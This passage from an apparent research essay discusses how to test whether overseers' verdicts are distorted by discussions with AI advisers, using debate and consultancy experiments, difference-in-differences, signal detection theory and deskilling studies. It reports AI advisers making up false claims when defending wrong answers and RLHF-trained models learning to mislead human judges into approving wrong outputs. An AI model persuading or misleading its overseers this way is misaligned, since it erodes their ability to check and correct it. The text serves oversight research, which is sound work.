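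When GPT-4 was put in the same role, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its bad arguments revealed that it was wrong. That result alone would suggest that an AI adviser poses little risk to human judges, but experiments with later models show that it was soon out of date.

Human judges have usually been more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported wrong verdicts in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about COVID-19, consultancy also raised judges' confidence even when they stayed wrong.

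The latest results, from October 2026, come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The flat average is not reassuring, because it would also appear if the adviser pulled judges equally hard toward right and wrong answers. Part of the gain from debate could have come from guessing, because its judges started below 50% and guessing again would have brought them most of the way back to that level.

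Hearing both sides removes the weakness that the assigned-side test measures, because the judge has no single advocate to follow, but it does not make the verdict reliable. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy and from 85.3% to 79.0% after a debate, though the drop after the debate was small enough to be due to chance.

### When the AI chooses its own side

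*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. Unlike in a consultancy, though, the model's side is not assigned at random. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case and noted that a real model may be right more than half the time.

The bound can allow for this. Suppose the AI argues for the right answer with probability q, the same on every case. Verdicts that follow the AI are wrong whenever the AI is, so the overseer's error rate is at least (1 − q)(p1 − p0). If p1 − p0 is 0.3, that minimum is 15% when q is 0.5 and only 1.5% when q is 0.95. By Liu and colleagues' figures, people in their quiz would have done better with the AI than alone as long as it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. Relying on an adviser that good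 is not a mistake, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that people generally rely on AI advice too little, even though they are poor at telling good advice from bad.

The unknown that the coin flip removed therefore returns outside the experiment. The experiment's numbers also may not carry over to an AI that is simply mistaken. An AI ordered to defend a wrong answer usually has to make things up, and Jones and colleagues found false statements in 94% of such conversations, against 7% when the AI defended the right answer. A mistaken AI may leave fewer clues, and people might follow it more readily than they followed the one in the experiment.

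The gap also measures only how the overseer responds now, not whether earlier exposure made them respond that way. To find that out, experimenters would need to run the same test on a snapshot from before the exposure, or on an unexposed overseer, and check whether the exposed overseer's gap is wider. The test also exposes the overseer to more AI arguments, half of them for the wrong side, and Costello and colleagues' results suggest that this could affect beliefs beyond the cases tested. Developers can discard the copies of an AI overseer used in the test, but people need a correction afterwards, which experimenters can give only if they eventually learn the right answers or at least which claims were false.

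Some questions overseers face have no single right answer, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful feature. The error bound doesn't apply to these questions because its derivation assumes that either approval or rejection is right. A large gap on such a question shows that the verdict depends on which side the AI argues, but not whether either verdict was a mistake. This dependence still matters to a developer, because whoever picks the AI's side has a large say in the verdict.

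## Changes concentrated on cases discussed with an AI

The assigned-side test leaves open what a year of discussions has already done to an overseer's verdicts. To find out, we can compare the cases the overseer took to the AI with the cases it kept to itself. In the invented example, the panel's approvals rose from 40% to 58% on the discussed cases and from 40% to 44% on the others, so the extra rise on the discussed cases was

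(58 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 14 percentage points

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The 4-point rise on the undiscussed cases is an estimate of what would have happened without the discussions, perhaps because of a new company policy or panel fatigue. The remaining 14 points, or 28 verdicts out of 200, are the estimated effect of the discussions. If verdicts on different cases are independent, the plausible range for that effect is about 5 to 23 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

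We could also count changes in both directions. The panel changed 30% of its verdicts on discussed cases and 16% on the others. That gap is also 14 points, but only because the panel happened to make 12 changes from approve to reject in each group. If the AI doesn't always argue for approval, the approval rate can stay the same while many verdicts change, so counting agreement with the AI is better. For the undiscussed cases, somebody can run the AI without showing anyone its output and record the side it would have taken. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

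### How the panel chose its cases

The subtraction relies on an assumption called parallel trends: without the discussions, both groups of cases would have drifted by the same amount. Write Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) for the verdicts the panel would give in the two rounds if it never discussed the case, with 1 for approve and 0 for reject. The assumption is that

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | discussed] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | not discussed]

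where E is the average over cases. Nobody can observe the left side, because the panel did discuss those cases.

*Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that if we know nothing about how the treated group was chosen, the parallel-trends assumption is safe only when every case would have changed by exactly the same amount without treatment. For approve-or-reject verdicts, that means in practice that no verdict would have changed without treatment. The panel changed 32 verdicts on cases it never discussed with the AI, so we have to ask how it chose which cases to discuss.

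Most people would take the hard or disputed cases to the AI, and people reverse themselves most often on those cases anyway. Suppose the panel would have reversed 30% of its hard verdicts and 16% of its easy ones on its own. The changes would then be concentrated on the discussed cases exactly as in the example, even though the discussions had no effect.

Approval rates can mislead in the same way. On its undiscussed cases, the panel reversed about 17% of rejections and 15% of approvals. If it had discussed only cases it first rejected, left undiscussed only cases it first approved, and the AI had not influenced its verdicts, approvals would rise from 0% to 17% among the discussed cases and fall from 100% to 85% among the undiscussed ones. Subtracting the second change from the first would give an apparent AI effect of 32 points.

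Economists have met this problem in studies of job training, because people tend to sign up when their earnings are low. Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed the NSW programme, a training scheme whose true effect is known from an experiment. Difference-in-differences gave a badly biased estimate, which was especially fragile because the trainees differed so much from the comparison group at the start. Adjusting for people's background characteristics reduced both the bias and the fragility. The panel's two groups both started at 40% approval, which rules out the crudest form of this mistake but not subtler ones. For example, the panel may have been wary of an unfamiliar kind of code, sought the AI's help with it for that reason, and been bound to relax anyway as the code became familiar.

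Choosing by lottery which cases to discuss with the AI removes the problem, because hard cases are then equally likely to land in either group. Overseers who object that they need help most with the hard cases could nominate the cases they want to discuss and let the lottery send half of them to the AI. The comparison would then cover only cases on which people seek help, which matter most here. If withholding help from the other half is too risky for live decisions, the overseers can run the lottery on frozen test cases.

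### Influence that leaks into the other cases

A lottery makes the two groups of cases alike, but the same panel judges both and can apply what it heard about one case to another. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to detain people before trial saw an algorithm's risk score only on even-numbered cases. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score even when it is shown, or infer patterns from the scores and apply them to cases without one. Either response would shrink the measured difference. Imai's team tested for such carry-over between cases and found none,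 but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect it.

If the AI's influence on the panel leaked into undiscussed cases, part of the 4-point rise on those cases came from the AI, and subtracting it understates that influence. In the extreme case where the panel adopted the AI's leniency for everything, approvals would have risen by 18 points in both groups, and the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero. The measure works best when the influence is limited to the discussed cases, and it can miss an overseer whose whole standard has shifted.

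Detecting a general shift requires comparison with an overseer who wasn't exposed to the AI. Suppose a comparable panel that never talked to the AI judges the same 400 cases twice, and its approvals rise from 40% to 41%. The AI's influence on the first panel would be 17 points on discussed cases and 3 points on undiscussed ones. The effect on undiscussed cases resembles what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost an algorithm's help with people who never had it. They propose measuring it by randomly assigning people to have help throughout, never have it, or start or lose it at staggered times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

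Such trials need many decision-makers. Wang and Baiocchi simulated decision-makers who rely more on an algorithm the more they use it. Their design estimated the algorithm's overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation once there were about 175 decision-makers if reliance grew strongly, and about 3,700 if it grew weakly. Few organisations have that many human overseers, but developers can make that many copies of an AI overseer.

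### Verdicts drift anyway

Overseers could skip the comparison group if verdicts on unchanged cases normally stayed put. Two recent studies suggest that they don't.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that stayed the same. Between rounds, the researchers tuned the AI system to the first set of ratings and had it choose the second batch. Ratings of the AI's ideas rose by 0.29 points on a ten-point scale, but the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each scientist's own drift, the change in ratings of the AI's ideas was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

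The correction is imprecise. The rise in the unchanged human idea's rating could be chance, and a single scientist's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the scientist's opinion had changed. The scientists also saw the unchanged idea twice, while more than half of the AI's second batch was new to them, so familiarity could have helped the unchanged idea more. Reading the AI's ideas may also have made the human idea look better by contrast, in which case exposure to the AI affected the reference too. The study is good evidence that the apparent gain was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the scientists as a group had become more generous.

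Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found drift in the opposite direction, with far more data. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. At that rate, the share would rise about 21 points in a year, more than the entire apparent effect of the invented panel's discussions.

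A change in who votes does not explain the rise. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, it was 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher on their first vote. The cases did change, though, because people kept writing new prompts. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and for conversation length, lowered the rise only to 1.57 points. But the log did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical questions.

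Rankings were steadier than ratings of acceptability. During 2024, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend, while verdicts of "both are bad" became steadily more common. An overseer who records which of two answers is better may therefore drift much less than one who records whether either is good enough.

The drift was also largely shared across models. Chen and colleagues examined 18 models with enough votes, 17 of which seemed to be getting worse. For each model, they estimated each month's drift from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting that shared drift cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method uses the same reasoning as difference-in-differences, with the other models as the comparison group.

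A panel's verdicts also drift when its members change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied people rating an AI system that conducts job interviews, and found that two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the system's raw scores stopped improving. Because the two reviewers had overlapped, the researchers could adjust for the difference between them, and the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. In the example, a stricter new panel member would not distort the comparison if they judged equal shares of discussed and undiscussed cases, but would if they mostly judged one kind.

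### Is a rising standard learning?

Chen and colleagues use a simple model of a "both are bad" vote. If the voter sees the two answers as having quality q_a and q_b, and accepts nothing below a threshold r, the voter rejects both when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

If the models and prompts stay the same, such votes can become more common because voters raise r, or because they read more closely, notice more flaws, and so perceive a lower q. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

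Closer reading would be learning, but a higher threshold usually would not be, since a voter who now expects more from AI hasn't necessarily discovered anything about the answer in front of them. A higher threshold need not be corruption either, because it reflects what people need if they use AI for more demanding work than they did a year earlier. For this reason, Chen and colleagues advise against removing all drift and suggest reporting one measure against a fixed standard and another against the current one.

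A website that measures satisfaction can let its standard shift with its users' standards, but an overseer who decides whether code meets a fixed safety requirement should not become stricter merely because recent models write better code. If exposure to those models made the overseer stricter without improving their judgment, the change would count as corruption, even though no AI had argued for rejecting anything and stricter verdicts may look responsible. The study does not establish that exposure was the cause, because the quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so any effect of exposure must build up slowly.

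Chen and colleagues propose that answers with planted flaws could help separate the possibilities. Closer readers should reject more of the flawed answers and still accept sound ones, while people with a higher threshold would also reject sound answers that fail to impress them. Until somebody runs this test, subtracting the shared drift risks removing learning as well, because every overseer may have learned from AI to spot flaws that they used to miss.

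### When the change carries over to new cases

If an overseer's verdicts change mainly on the cases they discussed with an AI, that looks suspicious, because learning should carry over to similar cases. Someone who has understood why one program is unsafe should recognise the same fault in another. Teachers have tested this idea with peer instruction, in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with their neighbours, and answer it again. More students usually get it right the second time, but this may be because they understood something or because they copied the neighbour who seemed most confident.

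*Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) added a third step to the votes before and after discussion, to tell learning from copying. After the second vote, 350 genetics students answered a new question alone, before being told the answer to the first. It tested the same concept with a different story. According to Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, 77% of the students who had changed from a wrong answer to the right one after discussion also got the new question right, compared with 44% of those who had been wrong both times. On the harder questions, even groups in which nobody had known the answer at first did better afterwards, so copying from someone who knew cannot fully explain the improvement.

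The gap between 77% and 44% probably overstates how much students learned from the discussion, because those who switched to the right answer may have been the abler ones. A comparison group that spent the same few minutes thinking alone would have helped measure the effect of discussion. The follow-up study, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (2011), compared discussion, a teacher's explanation, and the two together, and found the biggest gains from the combination, but it had no group that received neither discussion nor explanation.

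Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Instruction*, repeated the original experiment in two computing courses. About 20% of students in one course and 13% in the other answered wrongly at first, correctly after discussion, and correctly again on the new question, compared with 16% in genetics. They also describe two topics on which the class did about equally well after discussion. On one, the students could apply what they had learned to the new question. On the other, their understanding was fragile, and the discussion may have confused some who had been right at the start. A teacher who stopped at the vote after discussion would have missed this difference, and a panel that only judges its frozen cases again has the same limitation.

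The lack of carry-over has innocent explanations too. An AI might point out a specific bug in one file, and the overseer would be right to change that verdict and no other. Smith's students worked on concepts, which can apply to other problems, and Scheffer notes that the experiment did not test factual knowledge. People can also understand a principle but fail to recognize it in an unfamiliar setting. Porter and colleagues cite research showing that people find some versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle twice as hard as others, even though the versions have the same underlying structure.

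Carry-over doesn't prove learning either, because a corrupted standard also carries over to new cases, just as beliefs in conspiracy theories that the AI had never mentioned shifted in the experiments by Costello's team. It is more informative to look at which other verdicts shift. Suppose the AI argued that changes to a program should be approved because an automated test covers the part being changed. An overseer who has accepted that reason should approve more of the other changes that a test covers, but no more of the changes that no test covers. An overseer who has merely become more inclined to approve will approve more of both.

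We can apply this to the panel by splitting its 200 undiscussed cases into 100 that a test covers and 100 that no test covers. The table shows two ways the panel could have reached its net gain of eight approvals.

| Net change in approvals | Test covers the change | No test covers it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that took in the reason | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Panel that took in the preference | +4 | +4 | +8 |

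The overall rise is 4 points in both rows. The change on covered cases is 12 points higher than the change on uncovered ones in the first row, and the two are equal in the second. With only 100 cases in each column, chance could easily shift that difference by 6 points, so a real test would need more cases. The −2 is the most revealing figure because a general lean toward approval would not produce it. The AI never argued for rejecting anything, but its reason implies more caution about changes that no test covers.

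An overseer's approval rate can be written as a + b·F, where F is 1 if a case has the feature and 0 if it does not. A general lean changes a, and a new reason changes b. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate version to estimate how much weight each of eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, carried in their scientists' overall ratings. They found no significant change in the weights between rounds, so any drift in the ratings looked more like a change in a than in b, though 63 people are too few to rule out small changes in the weights.

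A change in b shows that the overseer picked up a rule, but the rule may be a bad one. If the AI taught the panel that tested code needs no further review, approvals would rise on tested code alone, as in the first row, and only the panel's accuracy on those cases would reveal the mistake. A change in a can be an improvement if the AI was right that the panel had been too strict about everything. The comparison can therefore distinguish an overseer who follows the AI's reasons from one who follows its conclusions, but it can't show that the reasons were good.

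Somebody also has to decide which feature is relevant, preferably before seeing the second-round verdicts. In the genetics follow-up, two reviewers who had not seen the students' results judged whether each pair of questions tested the same concept, and the researchers discarded five pairs that did not. Geneticists can usually agree on whether two questions test the same concept. But if the overseers and the AI disagree about whether a passing test should count in a program's favour, whoever sorts the cases by that feature has already taken a side.

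## Accuracy on cases with checkable answers

When cases have checkable answers, we can tell whether an overseer's verdicts have become worse without deciding which reasons should count. If an overseer judged a frozen case correctly last year and judges it incorrectly today, the new verdict is worse, whatever the AI argued and however much the overseer feels they have learned. Falling accuracy on frozen checkable cases is therefore the most direct evidence of harm. Measuring accuracy requires only an answer key, whereas interpreting the drift score requires estimating how often the AI was right, and testing for carry-over requires choosing which feature matters.

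The answer key has to come from a source other than the AI. If a company settles doubtful answers by asking the same assistant that its reviewers use, a reviewer who copies the assistant will appear to improve. Reviewers can also appear to improve because they remember a case or have since heard the answer, and this can hide a real decline. One remedy is to use two sets of equally hard cases. Half the reviewers judge the first set before exposure and the second set afterwards, and the other half do the reverse. If the overseer is an AI, one set is enough, because a restored snapshot from before exposure can judge the same cases as the current system, provided that neither has already seen them.

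In the invented example, the panel's accuracy fell from 80% to 74% on the checkable cases it had discussed with the AI and rose from 80% to 81% on those it had not. Subtracting one change from the other, as in difference-in-differences, gives

(74 − 80) − (81 − 80) = −7 percentage points

This could easily be due to chance. The panel changed 60 of its 200 verdicts on discussed cases, so about 30 of those changes should have been on the 100 checkable ones. A net loss of six correct verdicts then means 12 corrections and 18 new errors. If each change were equally likely to be a correction or an error, a split at least that uneven would occur about 36% of the time. The undiscussed cases add more noise, and the plausible range for the relative change runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall like this one, the panel would need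 to judge about 650 discussed checkable cases twice, which is a lot of work for people but not for an AI overseer.

### Discrimination and leniency

An overseer can lose accuracy by getting worse at telling good items from bad ones, or by becoming readier to approve everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgment under uncertainty, separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the overseer an impression of quality, that good items tend to make better impressions than bad ones, and that the overseer approves any item whose impression exceeds some threshold. Let H be the share of good items the overseer approves, and F the share of bad items. Then

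d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its middle. The quantity d' measures discrimination, the distance between the average impressions that good and bad items make. The quantity c gives the position of the threshold, which is zero for a neutral overseer, negative for a lenient one and positive for a strict one.

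The table shows an overseer before exposure and two ways in which the same overseer might have changed.

| | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy if half the items are good | Accuracy if 90% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% | 84% |
| After, more lenient | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% | 91% |
| After, less discerning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.76 | 0.00 | 81% | 81% |

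If half the items are good, accuracy drops from 84% to 81% for both the lenient overseer and the less discerning one. The lenient overseer can still tell good items from bad about as well as before and may only need a reminder of the standard. The less discerning overseer has lost some of that ability, which a reminder won't restore.

The last column shows how much accuracy depends on the mix of items. If 90% of the items are good, leniency raises accuracy to 91%, even though the overseer now approves bad items almost twice as often. A developer who tests overseers on cases with few bad items could therefore mistake growing leniency for improvement.

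The panel's accuracy may have fallen because it became more lenient. Suppose that 40 of its 100 discussed checkable cases are good and that it approved these 100 cases at the same rates as all discussed cases. The figures in the example then imply that it first approved 30 of the 40 good cases and 10 of the 60 bad ones, and a year later approved 36 of the good cases and 22 of the bad ones. Discrimination barely changes, from 1.64 to 1.62, while c falls from 0.15 to −0.47. On these assumptions, the AI did not make the panel worse at telling good cases from bad, but the panel approved more than twice as many bad ones.

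Whether that is harmful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When good and bad items are equally common, the lenient threshold in the table is the best choice for someone who thinks rejecting a good item is about 2.6 times as bad as approving a bad one. A shop choosing which product photos to publish might think so. A team that reviews code for security flaws should probably think approving a bad item is worse, and an AI that talked them into the lenient threshold would have harmed them without making them less able to tell good items from bad.

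Both measures also need many cases. With 50 good items and 50 bad ones, the margin of error on d' is about 0.6 either way, more than twice the loss in the table's last row.

### Harder outputs or worse judges

Most organisations will track overseers on current work rather than on frozen cases. An overseer's accuracy can then fall because the AI's outputs have become harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues produced such a fall on purpose-built tests (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained two small language models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge outputs from before and after training.

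For the reading questions, 35 freelancers each had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and they could see a model's answer and argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. The judges did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The table gives the percentage of wrong outputs that judges approved on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It also gives the judges' overall error rate.

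| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Overall errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

False approvals on reading questions rose by about 24 points under either signal, while the models' answers barely became more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they were not putting in less effort. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the judge's tests, and they were harder to read.

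How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll went through the code for their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model didn't have enough text to find the answer to about 86–88% of the reading questions. The reward model, which scored its arguments, saw none of the story. A model trained this way has little to learn except how to sound convincing. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

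Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the Chatbot Arena signal with a newer model and the full stories. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from roughly 52% to 50%. When they truncated the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so truncation cannot be the whole explanation for the original result. They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They think optimising for human approval clearly gives models an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators lack time to check long texts, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

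This weakens the training results more than the human results, because people did approve those wrong answers at those rates, however the answers were produced. It is unclear whether a competent developer's training would produce similar outputs. The reanalysis suggests that a model able to get approval by being right will often do that instead.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about changed overseers. Wen and colleagues write that RLHF "weakens humans' ability to evaluate", but they changed the outputs, not the evaluators. The same people judged both versions, and nothing suggests that they would have done worse on the old outputs afterwards. A developer can tell harder work from changed overseers by mixing frozen cases into current work. If accuracy falls only on the current work, the work has become harder, but if it also falls on the frozen cases, the overseers have probably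 changed.

### Skills after a spell with AI

Researchers test whether working with AI changes people's own performance by measuring it after taking the AI away. The best-known example is a study of doctors by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). It followed four Polish clinics that began using an AI tool to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the tool arrived, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool.

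The fall is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups of patients differed, and Zhou notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The detection rate also does not measure accuracy, because each examination has a new patient and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The fall may reflect poorer discrimination in the signal-detection sense, a stricter threshold for removing doubtful growths, or patients with fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI exposure only in this study.

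Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and fell to 36.3% after it was removed, but the final figure was no better than the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors, it stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were about the same.

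Thirteen doctors are too few to settle the matter, and the margin of error for the experienced ones allows a drop of roughly five points. Still, both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked with the tool on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, it would have more to do with attention than with skill, and an overseer's accuracy could depend on whether the test came during a period of AI use or some time after it.

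Schoolwork has clear right answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. After the researchers took it away, students who had used an ordinary chat version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had access, apparently because they had used it as a "crutch". A tutoring version with safeguards largely avoided the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an assistant that would supply the answer. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, its users did worse on the next problems and were less persistent than people who had worked alone.

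A similar pattern appears outside experiments. According to the education think tank FutureEd, a 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues found that students' odds of solving a word problem in a supervised exam fell by about a quarter after ChatGPT appeared. Performance on graphing problems, which ChatGPT was less able to help with, did not decline, so a general decline in mathematics does not explain the drop well. The researchers could not tell which students had used AI.

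Engineers who use AI may lose the ability to diagnose errors, which is the skill closest to oversight. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors. However, they had failed to learn something new, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

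Some people improve after exposure to AI. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints on mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned measurably more than the group without hints, though the two kinds of hint did not differ reliably. In colonoscopy, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their clinic adopted AI, and that the best detectors improved faster. An editorial on the study was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

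Professional Go players also seem to have learned from AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed millions of moves played between 1950 and 2021 and found that players made better decisions once programs had surpassed the best humans. A program graded the moves, so a player who copied the openings that programs play most would also have scored higher. That hardly matters in Go, because the programs' wins show that they play well. In code review, there is no comparable evidence that an AI's opinion should count as the correct answer.

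Whether people gain or lose skill when they use AI may depend on how much they reason for themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who reasoned more for themselves gained more ability. People who ask for help may also differ from those who don't, so the link between reasoning for oneself and gaining ability is suggestive. The askers' performance with the AI overestimated what they could do without it, which is a good reason to test overseers unaided.

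*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of this literature and concludes that it does not establish lasting skill loss. In one of the studies it covers, people checking claims immediately did better with the AI. But their accuracy before using it did not improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over several weeks. Checking claims is much closer to an overseer's job than working with fractions is. Most of the other experiments lasted a day or less, while the worry about overseers is about changes over months.

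### Gaining accuracy by giving in

A rise in accuracy can also mislead. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each person got four questions, and the AI was known to be right on three. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the AI, but the AI alone scored 75%.

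We can treat the participants as overseers who approve or reject the AI's answer. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, so they approved about 63% of its wrong answers. Their overall score implies that they approved about 82% of its right ones. This gives a d' of about 0.6, far below the value of about 2 in the table above. In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participants' own discrimination was probably weaker still. An overseer who approved everything would have H and F both equal to 1 and no discrimination, but an accuracy of 75%.

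In the main experiment, 106 people answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and after reading each one they spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong, though by less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Many participants treated finding nothing against the AI as evidence in its favour, and one wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

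Half the participants also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 74% for the others. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would steer a non-expert toward the truth. Arguments for both options helped more in the earlier experiment, raising accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, though not overall.

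Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with simple deference to the model. Tests of overseers whose verdicts have changed should include the same comparison. A reviewer whose accuracy rises from 55% to 75% by learning to always agree with an AI that is right 75% of the time is no longer a check on that AI. Separately scoring the checkable cases that the AI got wrong would reveal this, because the reviewer's accuracy on them would fall to zero while overall accuracy rose by 20 points.

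### The cases nobody can check

Developers need overseers most for questions without an answer key, such as whether a plan has hidden side effects or whether a model's stated reasons are honest. The biggest weakness of the accuracy test is that it measures judgment on questions with an answer key, so its results have to be extrapolated to the questions without one.

In the invented example, the panel changed about 30 of its verdicts on the 100 discussed cases that nobody can check. The effect on accuracy there could be anything from a fall of about 30 points, if every change was an error, to a rise of about 30, if every change was a correction. The checkable cases suggest a fall of six points, but only if influence works the same way on both kinds of case.

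Accuracy on checkable cases may not carry over to cases that nobody can settle. Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues to discount a bad adviser, and overseers get feedback on checkable cases. Overseers also probably know least about the questions that nobody can settle, so they are least able to resist false arguments about them. Persuasion can therefore change an overseer's opinions about acceptable risk without changing their verdicts on arithmetic or broken code.

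Developers can narrow the gap by spending more to establish answers. Wen and colleagues could check their judges' three-minute answers to reading questions only because several people had answered the same questions without a time limit. A company could draw a random sample of its overseers' real work and have experts check it with no time limit and as much testing as they like. Because the sample is random, the results apply to every case that such an effort could settle, including those that looked uncheckable to the overseer at the time. Other cases can be checked later, as when a plan approved in January has visibly failed by December. The test can't cover questions that no amount of effort or time can answer.

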